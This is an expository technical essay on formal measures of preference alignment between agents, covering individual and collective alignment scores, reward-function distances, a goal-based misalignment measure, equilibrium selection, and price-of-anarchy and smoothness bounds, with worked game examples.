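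This dispute is largely about what "conflict" means. Hausken distinguishes an interest dimension (how far preferences diverge) from a strategic dimension (how the players fight over the result). Axelrod had conjectured that, other things being equal, more conflict of interest makes conflictful behaviour more probable. Hausken's cases are a reason not to infer behaviour from a measure of interests.

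### Building individual alignment

Sourbut and colleagues define individual alignment (IA) using only the agent's and the principal's utility functions, so that the score doesn't depend on how either behaves. They want it to be 1 exactly when the two have identical preferences and 0 exactly when they have opposite ones. Replacing either utility function with another that represents the same preferences must not change the score.

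A utility function over a finite set of outcomes is a list of numbers, so we can treat it as a vector and give it a length. The rule for measuring length is a norm, m. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of squares, and the maximum norm is the largest absolute value in the list. IA then takes four steps:

1. Centre each utility function u by subtracting a number c(u) from every payoff. This number has to move with the payoffs, so that c(a·u + b) = a·c(u) + b. The mean has this property, and so does the midpoint between the highest and lowest payoffs.
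2. Divide the result by its own length, m(u − c(u)), so that the normalised function has length 1. If all payoffs are equal, leave it at 0.
3. Subtract one normalised function from the other and take the length of the difference. This is the distance d between the principal and the agent.
4. Set IA = 1 − d/2.

The first two steps remove the features of a utility function that do not affect the preferences it represents. If we replace u with a·u + b, where a is positive, the centre becomes a·c(u) + b. Subtracting the centre then removes b, and dividing by the length removes a. Two utility functions therefore have the same normalised form, and d is 0, exactly when they represent the same preferences. If the preferences are opposite, a is negative and every sign in the normalised function is reversed, so d is 2 and IA is 0. This is the largest possible distance, because two vectors of length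 1 are at most 2 apart.

Oddly, the rule for equal payoffs makes the distance 1 whenever a principal is indifferent between all outcomes and its agent is not, so IA is 1/2 whatever the agent prefers.

### Why the choice of norm matters

Opposite preferences always give an IA of 0, whichever norm we use. An IA of 0 guarantees opposite preferences only if the norm is strictly convex, meaning that the lengths of two vectors add up to the length of their sum only when both point in the same direction. The Euclidean norm is strictly convex, but the maximum norm is not. The definition in the paper's appendix is an inequality for all pairs of different vectors, which no norm satisfies because it fails for a vector and its double, but the proof needs only the standard definition.

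The maximum norm can give the lowest possible IA to an agent that shares some of the principal's preferences. Suppose the principal's normalised utilities for three outcomes are (−1, 0, 1). The exact opposite, (1, 0, −1), is at a distance of 2 under the maximum norm. An agent with utilities (1, 1, −1) is also at a distance of 2, since the largest single difference is still 2, so its IA is 0, the same as the exact opposite's. Yet this agent and the principal both prefer the middle outcome to a gamble with a 60% chance of the first outcome and a 40% chance of the third. The gamble is worth −0.2 to the principal and 0.2 to the agent, while the middle outcome is worth 0 and 1 respectively. With the Euclidean norm and centring on the mean, the agent's IA is 0.03, which is low but above the exact opposite's score of 0.

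Steps 2 and 3 must also use the same norm. If we normalise with the maximum norm but measure distance with the Euclidean norm, an agent with exactly opposite preferences is 2√2 ≈ 2.83 away from the principal, while the agent with utilities (1, 1, −1) is 3 away. The second agent would then count as less aligned, even though it shares some of the principal's preferences and the first shares none.

Strict convexity doesn't settle how to treat a rare but serious disagreement. Suppose there are 10,000 outcomes, half worth 0 to the principal and half worth 1. The agent has the same utilities except for one outcome, which is worth 0 to the principal and 1.1 to the agent. The Euclidean norm combines the differences across all outcomes, which gives an IA of 0.99. The maximum norm counts only the largest difference, which gives an IA of 0. Neither number is wrong as a description of preferences, but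 an IA of 0.99 doesn't reflect the fact that an agent free to pick any outcome will pick the disputed one.

### Individual alignment as a correlation

With the Euclidean norm and centring on the mean, IA turns out to be a correlation in disguise. Let x and y be the normalised utilities of the principal and the agent. Both have length 1, so the squared distance between them is

d² = |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y = 2 − 2x·y,

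where x·y is the sum of the products of matching entries. For vectors with a mean of 0 and a length of 1, that sum is the Pearson correlation ρ. Hence d = √(2 − 2ρ), and

IA = 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2).

The square root makes IA sensitive to small disagreements. A correlation of 0.99 gives an IA of only 0.93, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.5. Uncorrelated preferences give 0.29, so an IA below 0.5 does not necessarily mean that the agent is working against its principal. The two players in the prisoner's dilemma, with ρ = −0.8, have an IA of 0.05.

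Turner's objections to correlation therefore also apply here, but two of them are much weaker. Symmetry is not a defect in a measure of whether two sets of preferences agree. Sourbut and colleagues deliberately leave rationality out, because they measure each agent's capability separately and want to be able to vary capability and agreement between preferences independently.

Weighting all outcomes equally is still a problem, but the norm can be adjusted to give some outcomes more weight. Sourbut and colleagues give every outcome some weight, but leave open how much. They decide against counting only outcomes that can occur in equilibrium, because the equilibria that agents reach depend on their capabilities, and because the outcome of a game does not change how far two parties' preferences agree. If outcomes were instead weighted by how often they occur, all the weight in the prisoner's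 dilemma would fall on mutual defection, and a correlation cannot be calculated from a single outcome.

### The route game with passengers

In the route-choice delegation game, the first passenger likes the beachfront road better than the first car does, while the second passenger's payoffs nearly match the second car's. Sourbut and colleagues use the maximum norm in this example to keep the numbers round, and they centre each set of payoffs on its midpoint, which is 3 in all four cases. After centring, the largest absolute payoff is 1 for the first passenger and 3 for each of the other three. The arrows in the table point from the original payoffs to the normalised ones.

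| Roads (car 1, car 2) | Car 1 | Passenger 1 | Car 2 | Passenger 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3 → 0 | 2 → −1 | 3 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| A, B | 6 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 2 → −1/3 | 3 → 0 |
| B, A | 2 → −1/3 | 4 → 1 | 6 → 1 | 6 → 1 |
| B, B | 0 → −1 | 3 → 0 | 0 → −1 | 0 → −1 |

Car 1 and its passenger differ most when car 1 takes the beachfront road and car 2 takes the Autobahn. The gap is 1 − (−1/3) = 4/3, so IA is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. They rank three of the six pairs of outcomes in opposite orders. For car 2 and its passenger, the largest gap is 1/3 and IA is 5/6. They differ only in that the car prefers sharing the Autobahn to having the beachfront road to itself, while the passenger is indifferent between the two.

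The paper's appendix misprints the formula for the centre as half the difference between the maximum and minimum payoffs, when it should be half their sum. Both formulas give 3 for payoffs that run from 0 to 6. But the first passenger's payoffs run from 2 to 4, so the printed formula would give a centre of 1 and an IA of 1/6. It also breaks the rule in step 1, because adding 10 to every payoff would not change the centre.

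With the Euclidean norm and centring on the mean, the first pair has a correlation of −0.16 and an IA of 0.24, and the second has a correlation of 0.98 and an IA of 0.90. The pairs rank in the same order as before, but the values differ, so two IA scores are comparable only if they use the same norm and weights.

### Distances between reward functions

IA has a close precedent in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act from numerical rewards. Researchers in that field often want to know how far a learned reward function is from the intended one. Comparing the numbers directly would be misleading, because they can differ without changing the best policy (rule for choosing actions). Shifts and changes of scale have this effect, and so does "potential shaping", which adds a bonus when the agent reaches a state and subtracts a matching bonus when it leaves, so that the bonuses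 cancel over time.

EPIC, a distance that Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes all of these differences. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that EPIC first converts each reward function into a standard form without shaping, then takes the Pearson distance between the two results. That distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which the Euclidean version of IA subtracts from 1. A strategic-form game has no sequence of states, so IA can skip the step that removes shaping.

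Reward distances are useful because they bound how much harm a wrong reward function can do. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that the EPIC distance gives an upper bound on the difference in performance between the policies that two reward functions produce. DARD, a 2022 variant, also accounts for how the environment responds to actions, and predicts differences more accurately. The STARC family of distances, from 2023, gives both upper and lower bounds, so a large distance guarantees that some harm is possible. Any other distance with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

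Agreement often cannot be calculated exactly. EPIC's standard form requires the reward for every possible transition between states, which is feasible only in small environments. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* concerns comparisons in which few transitions are available. In simulations, Sourbut and colleagues sampled outcomes from randomly generated games and found IA much easier to infer than capability, but they could observe both the principal's and the agent's payoffs at every sampled outcome.

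Some distances leave out part of the disagreement by design. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) shows that a distance based on the performance of policies can be zero for two reward functions that differ only in a situation no policy reaches. IA would have the same limitation if its norm gave some outcomes no weight. An agent could then score a perfect 1 while disagreeing with its principal about those outcomes, and the disagreement would matter once a change in the environment made them possible.

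## Collective alignment and the bound it places on attainable welfare

Individual alignment (IA) compares two sets of preferences. For groups of any size, Sourbut and colleagues define collective alignment (CA), which compares each player's preferences with the welfare of the whole group. They use CA to bound alignment loss, the part of ideal welfare that no joint choice can reach.

### The formula

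CA starts from the same normalised utilities as IA, written here as vᵢ = (uᵢ − cᵢ)/mᵢ, where cᵢ is the centre of player i's payoffs and mᵢ = m(uᵢ − cᵢ). The number mᵢ is the player's magnitude, and it measures how strong the player's preferences are. It is large if the player's payoffs vary a lot between outcomes, and 0 if the player is indifferent between all of them. With M = Σᵢ mᵢ as the sum of the magnitudes, the definition is

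μ = Σᵢ (uᵢ − cᵢ) / M,

CA = 1 − Σᵢ (mᵢ/M) · m(μ − vᵢ).

The function μ represents the group's welfare. Its numerator is welfare minus a constant, and M is positive, so μ ranks all outcomes and gambles exactly as welfare does. Since uᵢ − cᵢ equals mᵢvᵢ, μ is also the average of the players' normalised utilities, weighted by the magnitudes mᵢ.

The term m(μ − vᵢ) is the distance between player i and an imaginary player who cares only about welfare. CA is 1 minus the average of these distances, again weighted by the magnitudes. Sourbut and colleagues justify the weights by arguing that a player's disagreement with the group matters more when the player has stronger preferences.

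We use μ for welfare without normalising it to length 1 because its length carries information. Opposing preferences partly cancel when we average them, which shortens μ. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the Euclidean norm, μ has a length of only 0.32, and each player is 0.95 away from it. If we stretched μ to length 1, each player would be 1.17 away and the group would score −0.17. That is lower than the score of matching pennies, which would still be 0 because its welfare is constant and can't be stretched. Sourbut and colleagues instead use μ because it leads to tighter bounds.

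For two players, CA has a simple relation to IA. The average μ lies on the straight line between v₁ and v₂, so if the players are a distance d apart, player 1 is (m₂/M)·d from μ and player 2 is (m₁/M)·d from it. The weighted average of the two is 2m₁m₂d/M². Substituting d = 2(1 − IA), where IA is the score between the two players, gives

CA = 1 − (4m₁m₂/M²) · (1 − IA).

When the magnitudes are equal, as they are in all four test games, the first factor is 1 and CA equals IA. With the Euclidean norm and centring on the mean, both are 0.05 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0 in matching pennies, 1 in the mammoth hunt and 0.35 in route choice.

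### When collective alignment is 1 or 0

If all players have identical preferences, they have the same normalised utility. The average μ equals that utility, so every distance is 0 and CA is 1. Conversely, CA can be 1 only if every term in the sum is 0. For players with positive magnitude, this requires vᵢ = μ, so they all have the same normalised utility and hence the same preferences.

The proof in the paper does not address one exception. A player who is indifferent between all outcomes has a magnitude of 0, so its term is 0 whatever the others prefer. A group of one player with a preference and one indifferent player therefore has a CA of 1, although their preferences differ. The welfare bound still holds, because every outcome gives the indifferent player its best payoff.

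At the other extreme, suppose welfare is the same at every outcome and we centre payoffs on their mean. The centred payoffs then sum to 0 at every outcome, so μ is 0 everywhere. Each normalised utility has length 1, so each player is at distance 1 from μ, and CA is 0.

With the Euclidean norm, CA cannot fall below 0. The weighted average of the squared distances from μ is 1 − |μ|², so the average distance is at most √(1 − |μ|²), which is at most 1. The average distance can equal 1 only when μ is 0, so CA is 0 only when welfare is constant.

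With three or more players, other norms can give a nonzero CA even when welfare is constant. Suppose three people compete for a prize worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others. Welfare is always 1, and the Euclidean norm gives a CA of 0. But with the maximum norm and centring on the midpoint, each person's normalised utility is 1 for winning and −1 for losing. The average μ is −1/3 at every outcome, each person's normalised utility is at distance 4/3 from μ in the maximum norm, and CA is −1/3.

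### Strength of preference and units

Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number leaves CA unchanged, because each player keeps its share of the total magnitude M. Multiplying only player 2's payoffs by 10 in the prisoner's dilemma raises that player's share to 10/11 and CA from 0.05 to 0.69. In matching pennies, the same change raises CA from 0 to 0.67, although the players' preferences are still exactly opposed. A high CA can therefore mean either that the players agree or that one player's payoffs are large enough to dominate the group's welfare.

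Sourbut and colleagues prove that CA stays the same if the individual preferences and the group's welfare ordering both stay the same. The proof also requires, roughly, that no player's utility is a combination of the others'. Matching pennies does not meet this condition. If the second player's stakes are 1, welfare is highest when the first player wins, whether the first player's stakes are 3 or 10. The players' preferences and the group's ordering are the same in both cases, but CA is 0.25 when the first player's stakes are 3 and 0.67 when they are 10.

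### The bound and its proof

Proposition 7 of *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* connects CA to welfare. In terms of sums, it states that

Σᵢ maxₜ uᵢ(t) − maxₜ Σᵢ uᵢ(t) ≤ K · M · (1 − CA).

The left side is ideal welfare minus attainable welfare, or alignment loss. On the right, 1 − CA measures disagreement, M restores the stakes that normalisation removed, and K is a constant that depends on the norm. It is large enough that two normalised utilities, or a normalised utility and μ, never differ at any single outcome by more than K times the distance between them. (The original statement uses average welfare, so its right side is divided by the number of players.)

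The proof replaces each player's own utility with the group's, and keeps track of the cost:

1. Let sᵢ be player i's favourite profile. Since uᵢ = mᵢvᵢ + cᵢ, ideal welfare is Σᵢ [mᵢvᵢ(sᵢ) + cᵢ].
2. By the definition of K, vᵢ(sᵢ) is at most μ(sᵢ) + K·m(μ − vᵢ). Ideal welfare is therefore at most Σᵢ [mᵢμ(sᵢ) + cᵢ] + K·Σᵢ mᵢ·m(μ − vᵢ).
3. Let s* be a profile with the greatest welfare. Because μ ranks profiles as welfare does, μ(sᵢ) ≤ μ(s*) for every player. The first sum in step 2 is therefore at most M·μ(s*) + Σᵢ cᵢ.
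4. By the definition of μ, M·μ(s*) equals Σᵢ [uᵢ(s*) − cᵢ]. Adding the centres back gives Σᵢ uᵢ(s*), which is attainable welfare.
5. By the definition of CA, Σᵢ mᵢ·m(μ − vᵢ) equals M·(1 − CA). Ideal welfare is therefore at most attainable welfare plus K·M·(1 − CA).

If CA is 1, the right side of the inequality is 0, so attainable and ideal welfare are equal. This is one of Sourbut and colleagues' requirements for any measure of collective alignment.

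### The bound in route choice

The route game shows where the proof can lose precision. With the maximum norm and centring on the midpoint, both cars have a magnitude of 3, and K is 1.

| Roads (car 1, car 2) | Car 1, normalised | Car 2, normalised | μ | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| A, B | 1 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 8 |
| B, A | −1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 8 |
| B, B | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

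Each car differs from μ by at most 2/3, so CA is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Sourbut and colleagues find this score intuitive because no efficient outcome comes close to giving both cars their best payoff, but the cars are not complete opponents. The magnitudes sum to 6, so the bound on alignment loss is 6 × 2/3 = 4, which is exactly the true loss.

The bound is exact here because both inequalities in the proof hold with equality. In step 2, each car's largest disagreement with μ occurs at its favourite outcome, the only one that matters for ideal welfare. In step 3, both favourite outcomes have the greatest possible welfare.

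In the prisoner's dilemma, the bound loses precision in step 3. Each player's favourite outcome is to defect alone, which has a welfare of 3, whereas mutual cooperation has a welfare of 4. The bound with the maximum norm is 3, one more than the true alignment loss of 2.

With the Euclidean norm and centring on the mean, each car has a magnitude of 4.33, CA is 0.35, and the bound is 8.66 × 0.65 ≈ 5.7. The extra slack comes from step 2. Each car disagrees with μ by the same amount at two outcomes, its own favourite and the other car's. The Euclidean distance combines both disagreements, but only the first matters for the most the car could get. This makes the bound too large by a factor of √2.

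| Game | Alignment loss | CA (maximum norm) | Bound | CA (Euclidean norm) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.05 | 4.2 |
| Matching pennies | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Mammoth hunt | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Route choice | 4 | 1/3 | 4 | 0.35 | 5.7 |

The maximum norm gives the tighter bound in all the games with a conflict of interest, but it is a cruder measure of the conflict. Under this norm, the prisoner's dilemma has the same CA as matching pennies, because only the players' opposite preferences about one of them defecting alone affect the result. Both players also prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, which slightly raises the CA under the Euclidean norm. The bound holds for either norm, since the proof does not use strict convexity.

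### The constant K

The proof needs K because CA summarises disagreement over all outcomes, while ideal welfare depends on a few particular ones. With the maximum norm, K is 1 because the distance is the largest disagreement at any outcome. K = 1 also works for the Euclidean norm, because no entry in a list of numbers can be larger than the square root of the sum of their squares.

Centring on the mean allows a slightly smaller constant. The entries of a centred function add up to 0, so it cannot have only one nonzero entry. With N outcomes, the largest entry is at most √((N − 1)/N) times the Euclidean length. For the four outcomes of route choice, this factor is 0.87, which lowers the Euclidean bound from 5.7 to 4.9.

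K hardly depends on N here, but the bound does, because the magnitudes grow with the number of outcomes. Suppose the first car has two identical buttons for each road. The game now has eight outcomes instead of four, but nothing that matters to the cars has changed. CA and alignment loss stay the same, but both magnitudes grow by a factor of √2, so the bound with K = 1 rises from 5.7 to 8. With 100 identical buttons for each road, it would be 57. The sum of the cars' best payoffs is only 12 more than the sum of their worst, so a bound of 57 would be uninformative. With the maximum norm, the bound would stay at 4. The simulations by Sourbut and colleagues, which use the Euclidean norm, also found looser bounds in larger games.

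If the norm averages the squares instead of summing them, the magnitudes no longer depend on how many copies of an outcome there are, but K becomes √N, so the product of K and the magnitudes stays the same. If the norm gives outcomes different weights that add up to 1, K is at most 1/√w, where w is the smallest weight. An outcome with a weight of 1/10,000 can thus require a K of 100. If an outcome has zero weight, no finite K exists, because the players could disagree about that outcome without affecting CA.

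### Low collective alignment without any loss

A high CA limits alignment loss relative to the stakes, but the loss can be 0 even when CA is low. In route choice, both passengers like it best when the first car takes the beachfront road and the second takes the Autobahn, which gives them 4 and 6, so their alignment loss is 0. But they disagree about other outcomes, so their CA is only 0.63 and the bound with the maximum norm is 1.5. The cars have more conflict between them than the passengers do, with a CA of 1/3.

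The contrast is sharper if mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3.1 instead of 2, while the other payoffs stay the same. Both players now like mutual cooperation best, so alignment loss falls from 2 to 0. They still have opposite preferences about who should be the lone defector, and their Euclidean CA rises only from 0.05 to 0.20. The bound stays at 4.2. For two players with equal magnitudes, it is the length of the difference between their centred payoffs, and raising both players' payoffs equally leaves that difference at (0, −3, 3, 0).

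CA can fall almost to 0 in this way. For example, two players with 11 strategies each have 121 possible outcomes. Suppose both players get 1.1 in one outcome, while in the other 120 one player gains 1 and the other loses 1, and each player wins in 60 of them. Their Euclidean CA is 0.005, close to the score of complete opponents, and the bound is about 22. Yet both players would choose the same outcome for the group, because 1.1 is the highest payoff either can get.

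Whether this counts against CA depends on what we want to measure. The two players' disagreements about the other 120 outcomes are irrelevant if they can pick an outcome together, but only those disagreements matter if something prevents them from reaching the best one. Alpha, the negative of alignment loss, describes only the first situation. CA reflects both, but it doesn't measure how much welfare the group could attain.

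Rearranging the bound shows that CA is at most 1 − (alignment loss)/(K·M), so players who must give up a large share of their stakes cannot have a high CA. In route choice with the Euclidean norm and K = 1, the limit is 1 − 4/8.66 = 0.54.

The bound is more useful when only a sample of outcomes is available, because anyone with the full payoff table can calculate alignment loss directly. Average distances are fairly easy to estimate from a sample, but the sample may not include the players' favourite outcomes. Turning the estimated distances into a limit on alignment loss still requires a value for K, which for an averaged norm means knowing roughly how many outcomes there are.

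### Attainable is not attained

A group with a perfect CA can still do poorly. The two bands in the mammoth hunt have a CA of 1 even when both gather, because the bound does not account for coordination loss.

Multiplying player 2's payoffs by 10 in the prisoner's dilemma gives a CA of 0.69, which is higher than that of the two cars or the two passengers, but the players still defect. Like alpha, CA does not depend on which player controls what, so it cannot reflect the incentive to defect.

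### Incompatible goals in a population

Calculating CA requires every player's utility at every outcome, which is rarely available for a large population. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that needs only the agents' goals. It is adapted from a 2017 model of public controversy, which measures how much of a population disagrees about a topic. The agents can be people, AI systems or both.

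The model divides life into problem areas, such as buying groceries or avoiding a collision. In each area, an agent a has at most one goal, gₐ, and a weight wₐ between 0 and 1 for how much it cares. For each pair of goals, a number c between 0 and 1 gives the probability that they are incompatible. The misalignment of n agents in one area is

Σ c(gₐ, g_b) · √(wₐw_b) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different agents a and b. Overall misalignment is the average over all problem areas. A score of 0 means that no goals conflict, so the scale runs in the opposite direction to CA.

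If all weights are 1, the score for an area is the probability that two agents picked at random have incompatible goals. The square root is the geometric mean of the two weights, which reduces the effect of a conflict that one agent hardly cares about. If either weight is 0, the pair adds nothing to the score.

For a population of n agents split into k equal factions with mutually exclusive goals, the formula gives n(k − 1)/(k(n − 1)). As the population grows, this approaches (k − 1)/k, which is 1/2 for two factions and 4/5 for five. The scores approach this limit from above, although Kierans and colleagues call it an upper bound. For example, two agents with incompatible goals have a score of 1, because the only pair is in conflict.

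One case study by Kierans and colleagues concerns a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. For groceries, the customer wants convenience at a low price, the retailer wants profit, and the recommender tries to maximise the value of the purchase. The conflict between each pair of these goals is set at 0.1. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying and the retailer wants to move its stock, while the recommender's goal stays the same. The conflict is 0.9 between customer and recommender, 0.5 between customer and retailer, and 0.3 between retailer and recommender. After weighting, misalignment is 0.09 for groceries, 0.42 for household goods and 0.26 overall.

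More than half of the household score comes from the customer and the recommender, so the model can locate a conflict as well as measure it. It can also show that the same agents are almost fully aligned in one area and far apart in another, which a single score would hide. But the researchers chose the conflict values and weights themselves, so their report that the scores match their intuition is weak evidence for the model.

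Averaging over areas can also hide a serious conflict. In a second case study, self-driving cars and pedestrians have goals in eight areas, from avoiding collisions with pedestrians to keeping an appropriate speed. Even if their goals are completely incompatible in every area, an evenly mixed population of 1,000 scores only about 0.11. Kierans and colleagues attribute the low scores to the many areas with low weights. For example, pedestrians give the cars' speed a weight of 0.01 and not being hit a weight of 0.99.

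We can infer little about welfare from the model, because it has no outcomes and no joint choices. To apply it to the four test games, we can treat each player's favourite outcome as its goal and set all weights to 1. The two bands in the mammoth hunt have the same goal, so they score 0. In each of the other three games, the players' goals exclude each other, so the score is 1. The model therefore gives the same score to the prisoner's dilemma, where both players can gain from cooperation, and matching pennies, where they cannot. A conflict value below 1 could distinguish the two games, but the model has no rule for deriving one from payoffs.

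A score of 0 is equally hard to interpret. Agents can score 0 if their goals are unrelated or if they could help each other a great deal, because Kierans and colleagues leave possible synergies between goals out of the model. They also leave out differences in power and acknowledge that the model doesn't address whether an agent's actions turn out well for the agent itself. In the mammoth hunt, the score is 0 whether or not the bands bring home a mammoth.

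## Coordination problems and the welfare lost in equilibrium

The two bands in the mammoth hunt have identical preferences, but they can still end up in the equilibrium where both gather, which gives a total welfare of 4 when 20 is attainable. The mixed equilibrium is slightly worse, at 3.8, because both bands hunt in only 1% of cases, and in 18% one hunts while the other gathers.

### Choosing between equilibria

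A game can have several equilibria with very different welfare. This creates what Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025) call the "equilibrium selection problem" in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, a well-established criticism of the Nash equilibrium.

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. It risk-dominates the other if it is the safer choice for players who are unsure which of the two to expect. In a game with two players who each have two strategies, we can test for risk dominance by taking each equilibrium and multiplying the two players' losses from deviating alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

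In the mammoth hunt, a band that abandons the joint hunt loses 10 − 1 = 9, and a band that abandons joint gathering loses 2 − 1 = 1. The products of the two bands' losses are 81 and 1, so the joint hunt is dominant in both senses. A band that thought its partner equally likely to hunt or gather would expect 5.5 from hunting and 1.5 from gathering. In any game of this size with common payoffs, the better of two strict equilibria also risk-dominates the worse one. Deviating from either equilibrium leads to the same mismatched outcomes, so a band loses more by leaving the one with the higher payoff.

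The criteria can conflict once the bands keep their own food. Suppose that gathering gives a band 8 whatever the other band does, a joint hunt gives each band 10, and a lone hunter gets 0. Both bands still like the joint hunt best, so alignment loss is 0. But hunting is now the better choice only if the other band hunts with probability above 80%. A band that deviates alone loses 2 at the joint hunt and 8 at joint gathering. The products of the two bands' losses are 4 and 64, so gathering is risk-dominant.

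Risk dominance is a reasonable guide for players with no shared history. But two bands that have gathered every year for a century have good evidence that they will gather again. In the original game, they will keep gathering as long as each believes the other has less than a 10% chance of hunting.

### The Traveller's Dilemma

At least one of the equilibria in the mammoth hunt is good. But Sourbut and colleagues prove that a game can lose nearly all its welfare even when it has a single equilibrium and a collective alignment (CA) close to 1. In their example, each agent shares its principal's preferences and responds perfectly to the other.

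The proof uses the Traveller's Dilemma, in which an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner separately what the suitcase was worth. Each owner claims a whole number from 1 to k. If the claims match, both owners receive that amount. If they differ, the lower claimant receives 2 more than the lower claim, and the higher claimant receives 1 less than the lower claim. These payoffs have the properties the proof requires.

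If the other traveller claims 100, claiming 99 pays 101, while claiming 100 pays 100. The best response to any claim above 1 is therefore to claim one less. The only equilibrium, even with mixed strategies, is for both travellers to claim 1. With k = 2, the game is the prisoner's dilemma from the four test games, where claiming 2 is cooperation and claiming 1 is defection.

The table shows what happens as the number of possible claims grows. It uses the Euclidean norm for CA and the ideal range for normalised regret.

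| Highest claim k | CA | Attained in equilibrium | Attainable | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 2 | 20 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 2 | 200 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 2 | 2,000 | 0.998 |

CA approaches 1 as k grows because the travellers' payoffs differ by at most 3 at every outcome, while each traveller's payoffs range from 0 to k + 1. Their interests therefore nearly coincide. But best responses depend on the small differences between neighbouring claims, where each traveller gains 1 by undercutting the other. Alignment loss is 2 for every k, so coordination loss accounts for nearly all of the growing shortfall.

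### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

The price of anarchy compares the best a group could do with its worst equilibrium. With payoffs, it is the highest attainable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. With costs, it is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. In both cases, a larger ratio means a greater loss. The price of stability is the same ratio with the best equilibrium in place of the worst. It measures the loss that would remain if someone could recommend an equilibrium to the players but could not make them follow a plan that isn't one.

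| Game | Attainable | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 10 added to every payoff | 24 | 22 | 22 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| Mammoth hunt | 20 | 3.8 | 20 | 5.26 | 1 |
| Route choice | 8 | 6 | 6 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The two ratios distinguish the kinds of failure. The mammoth hunt has a price of stability of 1, so a trusted recommendation to hunt would be enough for the bands to reach the best total. In the prisoner's dilemma and route choice, the players would ignore any recommendation that led to a better total.

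Adding 10 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.09, although total welfare is still 2 lower under mutual defection than under mutual cooperation. Subtracting 1 from every payoff instead makes equilibrium welfare 0 and the ratio infinite. The price of anarchy therefore needs a scale with a meaningful zero. Travel time has one, but the utilities of a preference ordering do not.

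### The smoothness bound

Finding the worst equilibrium of a large game can be difficult. The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden developed a way to bound the price of anarchy without finding any equilibrium. *On the Robustness of the Approximate Price of Anarchy* (2014) describes it as a "simple three-line proof".

Let W(s) be the welfare of profile s, and let s* be a profile with the greatest welfare. Write (s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for the profile in which player i alone switches from s to its part of s*. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth, with λ > 0 and μ > −1, if every profile s satisfies

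Σᵢ uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λ·W(s*) − μ·W(s).

The left side adds up what each player would get by making that switch on its own. If s is an equilibrium, the proof goes as follows:

1. No player gains by switching alone, so W(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s) ≥ Σᵢ uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ).
2. By smoothness, the right side of step 1 is at least λ·W(s*) − μ·W(s).
3. Moving the last term to the left gives (1 + μ)·W(s) ≥ λ·W(s*), so W(s) ≥ [λ/(1 + μ)]·W(s*).

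The price of anarchy is then at most (1 + μ)/λ. The mammoth hunt is smooth with λ = 1 and μ = 4.5. If both bands gather, each would get 1 by switching to the hunt alone, and the condition is 2 ≥ 20 − 4.5 × 4 = 2. If only one band hunts, it gets 1 by continuing to hunt and the other would get 10 by joining, so the condition is 11 ≥ 20 − 4.5 × 2 = 11. The condition also holds at the joint hunt. Every equilibrium is therefore worth at least 20/5.5 ≈ 3.64, just below the true minimum of 3.8.

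The method fits the prisoner's dilemma less naturally. When both players defect, a player who switches alone to cooperation gets 0, so smoothness requires μ to be at least 2λ. The bound on the price of anarchy is then at least 2 + 1/λ, and it approaches the true value of 2 only as λ and μ grow without limit. Anagnostides and Sandholm call smoothness with unbounded parameters pathological and exclude it from their results.

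For a single small game, calculating the equilibria directly is easier. Smoothness is useful when one pair of parameters covers a whole class of games, including games whose equilibria nobody has calculated.

The bound from the smoothness argument also depends on how the group's objective relates to the players' own. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) considers groups whose social cost need not equal the sum of the players' costs. If the players' costs add up to less than the social cost at even one outcome, the argument does not apply. If they add up to more at every outcome, the argument still gives a bound, but not a tight one.

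### Congestion games with linear costs

In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of facilities, such as the roads on a route, and the cost of using a facility depends on how many players use it. If costs are linear, the total cost in any equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the lowest possible total cost. *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis, 2008) gives a short proof of this bound as part of a more general result.

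In the simplest case, each user of a road loses as many minutes as the road has users. Let a(e) be the number of users on road e in an equilibrium, and b(e) the number in the best arrangement. In the equilibrium, the users of road e lose a(e)² minutes in total.

1. Suppose a player considers switching from its equilibrium route to its route in the best arrangement. Each road on that route would then have at most a(e) + 1 users. Since the player does not gain, its present cost is at most the sum of a(e) + 1 over those roads.
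2. Adding this up over all players gives Σₑ a(e)² ≤ Σₑ b(e)·(a(e) + 1).
3. For all non-negative whole numbers a and b, b(a + 1) ≤ a²/3 + 5b²/3. The equilibrium cost is therefore at most a third of itself plus 5/3 of the lowest cost.
4. Two thirds of the equilibrium cost is at most 5/3 of the lowest cost, which gives the ratio of 5/2.

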